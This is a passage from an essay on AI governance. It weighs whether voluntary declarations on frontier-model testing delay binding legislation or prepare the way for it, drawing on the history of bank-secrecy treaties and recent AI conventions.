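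### Whether weak guidance delays law or prepares it

Floridi worries that declarations take the place of law, and the history of bank secrecy gives this worry some support. Promises and weak treaties satisfied the OECD and the G20 for years before countries began exchanging account information automatically. Governments that could point to progress had less reason to demand more, and AI developers that have signed several texts can likewise cite them as progress when arguing against legislation.

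The delay does harm only if the law would have worked. Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that international treaties had mostly failed to achieve their intended effects, a result that Trager and colleagues cite. Treaties enforced through trade or finance did better. A vague AI treaty without such enforcement might therefore achieve less than a precise voluntary format that large customers insist on.

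Guidance can also prepare the way for law. It gives legislators definitions to copy and companies time to build the systems a law will require, which makes it harder to argue that compliance is impossible. The Common Reporting Standard prepared the way for laws on exchanging account data, and developers' voluntary frameworks helped do the same for California's SB 53. Ebner and colleagues, who see informal cooperation as a step towards stronger rules, point to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention followed years of non-binding principles, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not the testing of frontier models.

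The same text can have either effect, depending largely on what governments do while it is new. They could reduce the risk of delay by announcing a date on which they will legislate if too few companies have complied. The Paris declaration has no such date. If its signatories publish test results in a common format and legislators then make that format compulsory, the declaration will have prepared the way for law. If companies instead cite their signatures as a reason not to legislate, and governments accept this, it will have had the delaying effect Floridi describes.
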